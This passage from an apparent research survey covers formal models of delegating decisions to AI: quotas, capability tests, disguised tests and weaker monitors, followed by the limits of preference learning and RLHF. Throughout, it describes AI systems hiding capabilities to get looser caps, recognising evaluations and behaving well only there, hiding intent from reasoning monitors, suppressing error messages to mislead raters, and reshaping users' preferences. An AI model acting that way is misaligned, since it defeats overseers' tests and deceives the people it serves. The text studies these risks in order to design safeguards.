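The first version of the paper protects the principal mainly by restricting the data to rare characteristics. If treatment works for 25% of patients and the data only separate 1% of patients from the other 99%, a hostile system can't make the hospital treat the larger group, because at most 25 in 99 of its members could benefit. A hostile system can therefore cause mistreatment of at most 1% of patients, but a helpful system can also improve treatment for only that 1%.

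In the latest version, from June (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026), the hospital instead fixes the share of patients in each group who will get the treatment, and the AI system picks the patients. A quota of 40% leaves the best case at 0.4 but improves the worst from −0.6 to −0.4, because a hostile system can no longer change how many patients the hospital treats. A quota is also easier to check than the reasons for each choice. The new version gives a central role to limits on how informative the data can be. The first version treated these limits as an extension and worked out the best ones only for groups where treatment helps at most a third of patients.

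The effect of each safeguard in the 40/60 example is as follows:

| Arrangement | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital acts on the system's report | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| System fills a quota of 40% | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| System fills a quota of 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Quota of 20%, and no patient's chance of success below 25% given the data | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Halving the quota halves both the possible gain and the possible loss. Fudenberg and Liang prove that, in general, with unrestricted data, each extra unit of best-case gain raises the worst-case loss by one unit. A quota limits how much the principal has at stake but doesn't improve the ratio of possible gain to possible loss, so a principal who puts more than half the weight on the worst case should still refuse to delegate.

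Restricting the data does improve the gamble. In the last row, the data can identify patients who are certain to benefit, so a helpful system fills the quota with them. The data can't identify anyone whose chance is below 25%, so even if a hostile system picks the least suitable patients it can find, treatment works for a quarter of them. The possible gain is now twice the possible loss, so even a principal who puts 60% of the weight on the worst case should delegate.

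The restriction should apply in only one direction. When treatment usually fails, the default is to treat nobody and the system must find exceptions, so it needs data that point to clear successes. When treatment usually works, the system should instead see data that point to clear failures.

In the model, the principal can also delegate more safely for groups of patients whose success rate is closer to 50%. In Fudenberg and Liang's example with three age groups, treatment works for 44% of the youngest patients, 70% of the middle group and 10% of the oldest. The principal should stop using the system for the oldest group once the weight on the worst case reaches 0.56, for the middle group at 0.71 and for the youngest at 0.90. The oldest patients are hard to protect because no restriction on the data can raise the minimum chance of success above the group's average. A hostile system could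 fill any quota for them with patients, at least 90% of whom won't benefit.

Limits on information are harder to set in practice than quotas. The hospital is assumed not to know how the data relate to success, yet it has to know that nothing in them identifies a patient with less than a 25% chance of success. Fudenberg and Liang let the principal choose these limits freely and leave open how to derive them from real data. A language model that reads free-text medical notes might combine details that nobody thought were informative. The hospital can set a quota without knowing how the data relate to success. For an AI agent, a quota could limit how many payments it makes or files it deletes in a day, and the principal could enforce it without understanding the agent's reasons.

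### Tests of capability

A principal can also test an agent and use the result to decide what the agent may do. Leading AI developers do something similar. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, requires stricter safeguards as a model's potential for catastrophic harm grows. Such a policy can give a capable system a reason to score badly. Bergemann and colleagues ask how a developer should write the policy if systems choose their scores strategically and can hide capabilities but not fake them.

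Their first result is a revelation principle, a standard tool for comparing schemes of any form. A developer could interview a system, run a thousand tests on it or put it on probation. A much simpler scheme can produce any behaviour that such schemes produce. In the simple scheme, the system reports its preferences, abilities and information. It then receives instructions and rewards designed so that it does best by reporting honestly and following the instructions.

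The proof builds the simple scheme from the complicated one. For each possible report, the developer works out what a system that gave it honestly would have done under the original rules, then instructs the system to do that for the same rewards. If a system could gain by lying under the new scheme, it could also have gained by acting differently under the original one. The developer can therefore consider only schemes in which the system does best by being honest and obedient when looking for the best policy.

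Such a scheme has to deter combinations of the two, as when a system pretends to be weak and then uses a capability it has hidden. It doesn't need to deter weak systems from claiming to be strong, since they would fail the test. The principle guarantees only that good behaviour is one of the system's best options, so the system might choose another option that is equally good.

The value of testing then depends on how bias varies with capability. In the quadratic-loss example, the best cap for an agent with bias b is 1 − b. Suppose half of all systems are weak and can't take an action above 0.8, while the other half are strong and can take actions up to 1.

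If strong systems are less biased than weak ones, a test that only strong systems can pass lets the principal do as well as if it knew every system's bias. For example, if weak systems have a bias of 0.3 and strong ones 0.1, the best caps are 0.7 and 0.9. A strong system that pretended to be weak would only get a tighter cap, and a weak system can't pass the test for the looser one.

If strong systems are more biased, the same tests are useless. Suppose weak systems have a bias of 0.1 and strong ones 0.4. The principal would like to let weak systems go up to their own limit of 0.8 and cap strong ones at 0.6, but a strong system can fail the test on purpose to get the looser cap. The principal's best option is to cap both at about 0.71, which doesn't require a test. Delegating under this cap is still much better than deciding alone, with an expected loss of 0.047 rather than 0.083. If the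 principal knew which systems were strong, the expected loss would be 0.042.

Bias might also be highest at intermediate levels of capability. The best policy is then to put the same cap on all intermediate systems and a looser cap on systems that prove themselves highly capable.

The weak point of this analysis is that the principal must know in advance how bias varies with capability, which nobody has established for current AI systems. The pessimistic case also assumes that a strong system successfully hides its ability. Bergemann and colleagues cite work by Tice and colleagues, who tried to bring out hidden capabilities by adding a small amount of noise to a model. A reliable method of this kind would make tests useful again by stopping strong systems from passing as weak.

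### Tests that look like real work

Capability tests don't reveal how an agent will use its abilities, and a misaligned agent that recognises a test of its conduct can behave well until the test is over. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study tests that the agent can't tell apart from real tasks. Such tests are hard to arrange with people but easier with AI, because a developer can reset a system's memory or run many copies of it, so that the system doesn't know whether it has faced the task before.

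In the model, the agent chooses between a good action and a bad one. If the task is real, the principal gains G from the good action and loses 1 from the bad one. An aligned agent has the same payoffs. A misaligned agent gains R from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one. Tests themselves have no payoff, and everyone gets 0 if the principal does not deploy the agent.

Because a misaligned agent can't tell the situations apart, it has to take the good action with the same probability, γ, in all of them. Suppose the principal runs N tests and deploys only an agent that passes them all. A misaligned agent passes with probability γ^N and then earns (1 − γ)R − γ on average. Behaving well every time would get it deployed but would leave it worse off than staying on the shelf, so it has to gamble. Its best choice is

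γ = NR / ((N + 1)(R + 1)).

For R = 1, this gives:

| Number of tests | Chance of the good action each time | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.42 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.04% |

Ten tests are enough to screen out almost every misaligned agent. When a misaligned agent badly wants to be deployed, the principal may prefer to discipline it instead. If R = 9, the agent would accept deployment even if it had to take the good action almost 90% of the time. With G = 1, the principal would then gain 0.8 on average. The principal could do this by running many tests and deploying any agent that behaves well in nearly 90% of them.

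Disciplining works this well only if the principal can commit to the policy. A principal who expected the agent to behave well nine times in ten would want to deploy it whatever the tests showed, so the agent would have no reason to behave well. Screening doesn't need a commitment. Chen and colleagues also show that, with enough tests, a principal who commits can screen almost perfectly even when the agent gets partial clues about whether a task is real.

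The principal can also keep an agent unsure whether it is being tested by letting it remember the tests but varying their number at random. This can work equally well, but only if the principal can commit to the random number in advance. The tests are useless without that commitment, because the principal must sometimes deploy an agent it hasn't tested.

The whole method depends on the agent being unable to recognise a test. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives the example of Volkswagen, whose software detected emissions tests in some diesel cars. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) imagine a company that runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant before using it 10,000 times, and initially thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code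 in a random 1% of cases, passing every test would cut the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But an assistant that recognised tests would pass them all whether or not it was aligned, so a perfect score would leave the odds even.

A system can behave differently in tests without planning to. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment by Wilke and colleagues, who bred digital organisms and used test episodes to weed out those that reproduced too fast. The organisms evolved to reproduce quickly in every episode except the tests. In another of their examples, HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but began rejecting them months later, when an update took effect, so no test that ended before then could have caught the change.

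The assumption is also doubtful for current models. Bergemann and colleagues report that Anthropic's Opus 5, released in 2026, can distinguish evaluations from deployment when asked, although in more realistic tests it rarely says that it thinks it is being tested. The method fails if the agent is more suspicious in tests than in real tasks, because it can then behave well in tests and badly in real tasks. Suspicion alone doesn't cause this failure, since an agent that suspected a test everywhere would also behave well in real tasks.

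### Better alignment or better knowledge of it

Developers can also try to learn what a system aims for by studying its internal workings, which is known as interpretability research. Bergemann and colleagues ask how the value of interpretability depends on how well aligned the system already is. They describe a training method by the mean m and variance v of the bias among the systems it may produce. Better alignment means a lower m, and better interpretability means a lower v.

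If the agent has full discretion, the expected loss is m² + v, so improving alignment doesn't change the value of improving interpretability, or vice versa. If the principal can set a cap, the best one is 1 − √(m² + v), so equal reductions in m² and v loosen it equally. But under the best cap, alignment and interpretability become complements, so improving one makes improving the other more valuable. A well-aligned agent gets a lot of discretion, so the principal gains more from knowing that the agent will use it predictably.

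The table below applies their formula to two training methods. Under each, the bias is equally likely to take either of two values. The last column gives the expected loss if the principal can inspect the finished system, learn its bias and set the cap accordingly.

| Possible biases | Loss with one cap for both | Loss if every system has the average bias | Loss if the principal learns the bias |
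|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.2 | 0.0154 | 0.0087 | 0.0147 |
| 0.2 or 0.4 | 0.0549 | 0.0540 | 0.0520 |

Removing the spread cuts the loss by 0.0068 for the better-aligned method but by only 0.0009 for the worse one, as the theory predicts. Inspection shows the opposite pattern, cutting the loss by 0.0008 for the better-aligned method and 0.0029 for the worse one.

The result of Bergemann and colleagues therefore applies better to training that produces more predictable systems than to research that reveals what a given system is like. They also find that when the average bias is high enough, a smaller variance can increase the loss. This makes sense if the variance describes the systems themselves, because the cap limits the harm from the most biased systems while the least biased still do useful work. If a smaller variance only meant more information, it would not be expected to increase the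 loss, because a principal can always ignore information.

### A weaker system as monitor

A principal who can't inspect a strong system may be able to have a weaker but more trusted system do it, for instance by reading the strong system's written reasoning. In the model of Bergemann and colleagues, the weaker system is a monitor that sees the strong agent's bias exactly but knows nothing about the task. The principal decides how much power to give this monitor, which also has a bias of its own.

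A monitor with the least power can only approve or reject the strong agent, and if it rejects the agent, a fixed default action is taken. With more power, the monitor can choose which actions the strong agent is permitted to take, and with the most, it can set the strong agent's rewards. Extra power never hurts the monitor, but it can hurt the principal, because the monitor uses it to steer the strong agent towards the action the monitor prefers.

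In their numerical example, the monitor has a bias of 0.1, and the strong agent has either a bias of 0.3 or none. The principal's expected losses are:

| Chance that the strong agent is biased | Monitor approves or rejects | Monitor chooses permitted set | Monitor sets rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0045 | 0.0057 | 0.0100 |
| 10% | 0.0090 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 |
| 30% | 0.0270 | 0.0209 | 0.0100 |

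A monitor that sets rewards always makes the strong agent miss by 0.1, even when that agent is unbiased, so the monitor is worth using only if the strong agent is biased often enough.

Bergemann and colleagues then show that the principal can get the ideal outcome from a biased monitor while knowing only an upper limit on the monitor's bias. The principal writes a menu of reward schedules, each of which exactly cancels one possible bias of the strong agent, and the monitor picks one. The schedules are designed so that if the monitor picks one that doesn't match the strong agent's bias, the agent will sometimes prefer an extreme action. The monitor dislikes that action far more than it likes any gain from cheating, so it picks the right schedule.

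The trap works because the monitor never makes an honest mistake. Suppose the right action is always between 0 and 1, the extreme action is 1.6, and the monitor's bias is at most 0.1. If the monitor underestimates the strong agent's bias by 0.05, the strong agent takes the extreme action in 5% of cases. The expected loss is then about 0.022, roughly a quarter of the loss from not using AI at all. Mistakes are likely, because a system's written reasoning doesn't always reveal its aims. Baker and colleagues, whom Bergemann and colleagues cite, found that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to hide its intent while still cheating.

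### What the principal has to know

Each model drops the assumption that the principal knows how aligned the agent is, but replaces it with other things the principal must know:

| Model | What the principal must know | What the principal controls |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Liang | Success rate in each group, and how informative the data could be | Quotas and data |
| Bergemann and colleagues, on capability tests | How bias varies with capability | A cap that depends on the test result |
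| Chen and colleagues | Which action is good, and how much a misaligned agent wants to be deployed | Tests and the rule for deployment |
| Herrmann and colleagues | How likely the agent is to have various beliefs and values, and which decisions will arise | Whether to delegate |

Fudenberg and Liang's approach requires the least knowledge about the agent and the most about the task. A hospital with good records could meet most of its requirements. Herrmann and colleagues' framework needs quantities that are much harder to obtain, since nobody has a well-founded probability distribution over a new AI system's values. Their framework is more useful for showing what a decision to delegate depends on than for calculating the answer.

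The models also assume that the agent consistently maximises something, which Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge rarely holds in practice. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), one AI agent earned a fee when a user delegated to it, but the reports it chose earned 18.1% less than the best available ones would have. Such an imperfect response to incentives is a poor basis for results that need an exact one.

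The results depend on this assumption to different degrees. Fudenberg and Liang's worst case still holds, because a quota limits the harm whether the agent is strategic, confused or broken. The tests that Chen and colleagues propose catch a clumsy misaligned agent more easily than a strategic one, provided it is equally clumsy in tests and in real work. The menu of reward schedules with traps depends on the assumption most, because both the monitor and the strong agent have to optimise correctly. Preferences that depend on the prompt are a further problem for every kind of test. Bergemann and colleagues suggest reading their results as conditional on the prompt, but then a test under one set of instructions may show little about how the system will behave under another.

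Fudenberg and Liang, like Chen and colleagues, assume that the agent is either fully aligned or directly opposed to the principal. Real systems are more likely to be somewhat misaligned on particular kinds of task, so these models probably overstate the danger from an average system. Fudenberg and Liang name partial alignment as an open problem. They also consider only a single round of decisions, so the principal can't learn from results and withdraw the system.

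Finally, all four models take the principal's wishes as given. The hospital knows what counts as a successful treatment, and the principal in Chen and colleagues' model recognises a bad action when it sees one. An evaluator who can't tell secure code from insecure code couldn't run the tests in these models, and neither could a user who hasn't yet worked out what they want.

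## What choices and ratings cannot reveal about preferences

AI systems learn what people want mostly from what people do and which of two outputs they rate higher. Each kind of evidence leaves some questions open, no matter how much of it a developer collects.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward someone is pursuing from their behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first formal treatment of the problem. They found that many rewards fit the observed behaviour, even assuming that it is optimal. One is a reward of zero everywhere. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that this reward makes every course of action optimal, so no behaviour can rule it out. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. This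 method selects a usable reward, but the person may still have been pursuing a different one.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which action is best. But suppose someone always walks home through a park, and that is also the shortest route. A system that has seen only this walk can't tell whether the person likes parks or short walks. It can still predict tomorrow's walk, but it may choose the wrong route for them in a city where the shortest one follows a motorway.

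Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this kind of ambiguity can remain even with infinite data, both for demonstrations and for comparisons. Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, under the standard models of behaviour, the ambiguity does no harm as long as the system uses the reward in the environment where it learned it. However, the reward is not guaranteed to carry over to a new environment. Watching the same person in several environments narrows the range of possible rewards.

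### Goals and mistakes are hard to tell apart

People also make mistakes, so an observer has to infer both what they want and how well they pursue it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, so the observer cannot rule out any reward without making assumptions about the planner.

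Their example is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and only one possible pair of cards would let Bob beat her. That pair is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and think Bob's hand is weaker, given the odds. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and think his hand is stronger, given his confidence. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but calling is sensible under either explanation.

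We can normally tell whether Alice wants to win by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, because we assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows. An observer who allows for any planner, meaning any way of turning preferences into actions, could still maintain that she wants to lose and always does the opposite of what would achieve it.

Scientists usually discard such explanations because they are needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three absurd explanations of any behaviour come out about as short as any explanation can be:

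- The person wants nothing and behaves this way regardless.
- The person's only goal is to do exactly what they do, and they are perfectly rational.
- The person wants the opposite of that and is perfectly irrational.

Some wrong explanations of a person's behaviour need only a description of the behaviour plus a few extra lines of code. A correct explanation also has to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter. It is probably longer, because it has to include the size of every bias, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this rather than prove it. For instance, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that reversing both the reward (what the person wants) and the planner (how they act on it) in any explanation gives another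 of about the same length, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. Their proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since an artificial one could make any chosen explanation short.

People nevertheless judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and say people couldn't have learned them from behaviour alone. An AI system needs such assumptions too. A language model can learn many of them from text in which people explain one another's actions, though it also learns any mistakes in those explanations.

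*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more principled assumption, resource rationality, which treats most errors as the result of using limited time and attention sensibly. Acting out of habit, for example, saves the effort of planning. This assumption would exclude the perfectly irrational Alice and give more weight to decisions that people had thought about for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered the idea and thought it extremely difficult to apply. They also objected that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. That objection seems weaker if the assumption covers only how people reason, not what their goals are.

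### The noisily rational model

Most systems that learn from people use a much cruder assumption, that people are noisily rational. They choose better options more often than worse ones, and make fewer errors when the difference is large. If u(A) and u(B) are the values of two options to a person, the probability of choosing A is

P(A over B) = e^(βu(A)) / (e^(βu(A)) + e^(βu(B))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B)))).

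The number β measures how reliable the choices are. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the probability that they pick the better option approaches 1. This model is called the Bradley-Terry model when it describes comparisons, and Boltzmann rationality when it describes behaviour in general.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, uses this formula. Raters compare pairs of responses. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives each response the score that makes the raters' choices most probable under the formula. With β = 1, a response that wins 73% of comparisons against another scores 1 point higher, and one that wins 88% scores 2 points higher. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses with high scores, while keeping it close to the original model.

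Raters' errors are useful because they show how strong a preference is. If raters always chose the better response, the data would show which one they preferred but not by how much. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that, in some tasks, comparisons without errors cannot reveal which behaviour is best.

The same paper found that comparisons can leave the reward ambiguous even when raters make no errors. Suppose raters compare short clips of a robot in a maze, and the true reward is −1 for each step, so the robot should leave quickly. Adding 2 to every step makes the reward +1, and the robot then does best by never leaving. But both clips in a pair have the same length, so the change raises their totals equally, and the raters' choices can't show which reward is the true one.

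### What happens when the model of error is wrong

The formula treats every error as random noise of the same kind, but raters may find some qualities harder to judge than others. Suppose raters value a chatbot's accuracy and style equally, at 1 point each. They choose the more stylish of two otherwise equal answers 73% of the time, but they often miss factual errors and choose the more accurate one only 60% of the time. The fitted reward for accuracy is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so training rewards the chatbot less than half as much for accuracy as for style. If wrong answers sound more confident and raters choose them 55% of the time, the fitted reward for accuracy is negative. Collecting more ratings makes the developer more confident in these estimates without correcting them.

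Skalse and Abate studied how wrong a model of behaviour can be before the inferred reward becomes seriously wrong. The standard models tolerate some kinds of error, but a mild mistake about how people discount the future, or about how their actions affect the world, can make the inferred reward very inaccurate. Suppose each step of delay reduces an outcome's value to a person by 10%, and the person is indifferent between 1 point now and an outcome thirty steps away. That outcome will be worth 23.6 points to them when it arrives (23.6 × 0.9³⁰ = 1). An observer who assumes a reduction of 5% per step will infer only 1/0.95³⁰ = 4.7 points, about a fifth of the true figure. Most methods assume a constant discount rate, although many behavioural studies suggest that people discount steeply at first and then more slowly.

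Chan and colleagues, whom Skalse and Abate cite, confirmed in experiments that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that making the model more accurate reduces those errors.

### Pooling ratings from different people

Developers usually fit a single reward model to ratings from many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when raters disagree and see every pair of responses equally often, the model ranks responses by their average win rate against the others. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points for their position on each ballot.

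For example, suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A over B over C, and 40% rank them B over C over A. Their win rates are:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

The reward model scores B highest, although majorities prefer A to B and A to C. B wins because everyone places it above C. The outcome also depends on which pairs the developer shows raters. If they never compared B with C, A would come first.

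Whether B is the wrong choice depends on how strongly the raters prefer one option to the other. Suppose the majority values A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the minority values A at 0 and B at 1. B then has an average value of 0.94, compared with 0.6 for A. But if the majority values B at 0.1 and the minority at 0.2, B's average falls to 0.14 and A is far better. Raters who answered without error would give the same rankings in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons.

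A hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions illustrates the danger. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but it deprives poorer students of information they need to pay for college. The pooled ranking matches average values if raters disagree to a similar degree about every answer, but here their disagreement is concentrated on the answer that mentions Pell Grants.

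Raters can also disagree because they were given different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which raters judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. A model trained on both kinds of rating preferred the harmful answer to the safe one in 25% of cases, compared with 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness. They also trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. Judging answers by the low end of that range cut the rate to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This works because a wide range is a sign that raters disagreed, even when nobody recorded why.

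### How much value pooling can lose

If each rater is noisily rational, their errors contain some information about how strongly they feel, so pooled ratings might still lead to the answer with the highest average value. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far short of that value a method can fall. It defines a method's distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that the method may achieve only half the average value that was possible.

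Suppose β = 5 and every answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person. One answer, X, is worth 1 to 20% of people and nothing to the rest. Each of the other answers is worth 0.1 to the remaining 80% and nothing to the minority. Members of the minority choose X over another answer 99% of the time, while members of the majority choose the other answer 62% of the time. X therefore wins about half of its comparisons, as does every other answer, even though its average value is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but a person can't choose an answer more than 100% of the time, so strong preferences count for less than they should.

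Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5.0 at β = 10. Noisier raters (lower β) cause less distortion because their choices are more nearly proportional to how strongly they feel. If each person makes several comparisons, a method could in principle look for patterns within each person's answers, but the limit still applies to the usual methods.

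Standard training from human feedback can do much worse than this limit because it has to keep the chatbot close to the original model. Suppose most comparisons involve a popular answer that the original model almost never gives. The reward model then fits those comparisons at the expense of the rarer comparisons between answers the chatbot can realistically give, and may rank those answers in the wrong order. In the worst case, the distortion grows exponentially with β. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback always achieves the best possible guarantee. It trains the chatbot to win comparisons against the strongest rival that is equally close to the original model.

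These are worst cases, and the exponential one arises only when raters compare a very different mix of answers from the one the original model produces. Gölz and colleagues do not determine how badly standard training can do when the two mixes match. Their analysis also applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by pooling users' comparisons in the same way. Its top-ranked chatbot could be much less useful to the average user than one ranked below it.

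### Raters who see only part of the work

The theory so far assumes that raters know what they are rating. A person who rates a coding agent may see only its final summary, which makes this a hidden-action problem. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) identifies two ways training can then go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the agent makes its performance look better than it is, for example by suppressing error messages so a failed installation looks like a success. In overjustification, the agent goes to unnecessary lengths to impress the rater, for example by adding a long log to prove that the installation worked when the user wanted a short answer. Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training from human feedback must produce one or both.

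A developer who knows exactly what the raters can see can take that into account when interpreting their ratings. Sometimes the ratings then determine the value of every course of action, up to a constant that doesn't affect how they compare. In other realistic cases, ambiguity remains. For instance, if a deleted file never shows up in anything the rater sees, the ratings may contain no information about how much the rater would have minded the deletion.

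### Raters with reasons to misreport

Raters who care about the result may also answer dishonestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count is known to reward this, so training on pooled ratings does too. In the example with three answers, the 60% who prefer A can get it by pretending to prefer C to B. The other 40% can respond in kind:

| What raters report | A | B | C | Winner |
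|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | B |
| The 60% put C above B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | A |
| Both groups put C above B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | C |

The minority has reason to lie because it prefers C to A. But the system then selects C, even though every rater prefers B. The majority doesn't have to act as a bloc, because A wins once slightly more than a third of its members misreport.

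Paid raters who will never use the chatbot have little reason to do this. The risk is greater when the raters are users, or companies whose products the chatbot might recommend.

Strategic behaviour can also help an assistant learn. A person who knows the assistant is watching can choose actions that make their goal obvious, as a teacher would. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* shows that this can be much more efficient than having the assistant imitate ordinary behaviour. But when people use their actions as signals, the assistant can do arbitrarily badly if it misinterprets them.

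### Preferences that the system can change

An AI system can also affect what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this by replacing the person's single reward function with one for each state of mind the person could be in. The system's actions can move the person from one state to another.

In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. He values the first at −100 points, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at +100. If the system scores each step by what Bob wants at the time, it loses 100 points once and gains 100 at every later step, so over three or more steps it gets the highest total by converting him. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of simple cases, a system that plans far enough ahead can always raise its total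 score by changing someone's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, whereas one that plans further ahead would account for the resulting loss of users' trust. Using the person's original preferences can fail too. Derek, for example, wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that serves his original wishes makes him a poet and keeps him one, however miserable he becomes.

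Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found a flaw in each:

| What the system tries to satisfy | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | Rewards converting Bob |
| Preferences at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so rewards influence even more |
| Preferences at the start | Can lock people into old wishes, or make Derek miserable |
| Preferences people would have had without the system | Can't help people improve on them, and can still cause unwanted influence |
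| Preferences at each moment, without changing how they develop | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Preferences about the next step only | Allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Any improvement on doing nothing that every possible set of preferences accepts | Often permits only doing nothing |

Mathematics alone can't determine which influence is legitimate. The same numbers as in Bob's example could describe a change that most people would welcome, so the observer needs a normative assumption, as with Alice's poker hand. *Constructive Alignment (2026)* similarly argues that judging systems only by whether they satisfy expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's choices from one that achieves its aim by shaping what they want.

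### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences, except in narrow tasks. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and that the preferences they form depend on the situation. Sometimes people form no preference. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security without political freedom may find neither option better, yet not regard them as equal. A reward function can't represent this because it has to give each option a number.

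Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. For a general assistant, the standard is what a good assistant would do, which includes admitting uncertainty about what the user wants, helping with hard choices without pretending to know the answer, and avoiding manipulation. A good assistant may also refuse to harm others. They point out that developers already do something like this, since raters usually judge whether a response is helpful or harmless, not whether they would personally like to receive it.

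A defender of preferences can reply that most of these objections apply to the preferences people happen to express, and that a system could aim instead at what people would want if they were better informed and had thought longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution, but it doesn't help when someone's values change without becoming better informed, as Derek's might.

The stronger reply is that if the standards rest on agreement, they still depend on preferences, since what people agree to depends largely on what they want. Developers would also have to find out which standards people accept, and would face many of the same problems. Raters disagree about what is harmful, see only part of what a system does, and could misreport their views to influence the rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that majority judgements of harm can overlook harm to minorities. They also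 accept that an assistant still has to learn each user's preferences to help.

The reply shows that role standards are still subject to the limits of elicitation, but reduce how much a system has to infer about each person. A rule against hiding error messages protects users whether or not their ratings reveal that they mind. A rule against manipulation would protect Bob even if no one had settled which of his preferences count. When someone's preferences are unclear or incomplete, as in the choice between poverty and political freedom, a system held to the standard of a good assistant would still explain the options and leave the decision to the person.

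## Why an uncertain agent should let a human decide: the off-switch game

An agent that serves a person without knowing exactly what they want can often do better by letting them decide. Two models from 2016 formalize this idea. The assistance game describes how an agent can help someone whose goals it still has to learn. The off-switch game, a one-step version, shows when such an agent would let a human turn it off.

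### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines an assistance game as one in which a human and an agent receive the same reward. The reward depends on θ, which describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the agent starts with only a probability for each possible value of θ. At each step, both see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. The agent always aims to maximise the human's reward, so if it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring that person coffee, not to want coffee for itself.

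In an assistance game, misalignment comes only from what the agent doesn't know, so the bias b should shrink as the agent learns.

Sharing a reward with the agent also gives the human a reason to teach it. Suppose a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, and the agent then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ = 0.49, staples are worth slightly more, so a human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. But an agent that saw this would conclude that the human prefers staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the agent can infer that the two are worth about the same and make 50 of each, worth 50. This lowers the value of the human's items by 0.02 but raises the value of the agent's by 4.1. In the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever θ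 is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

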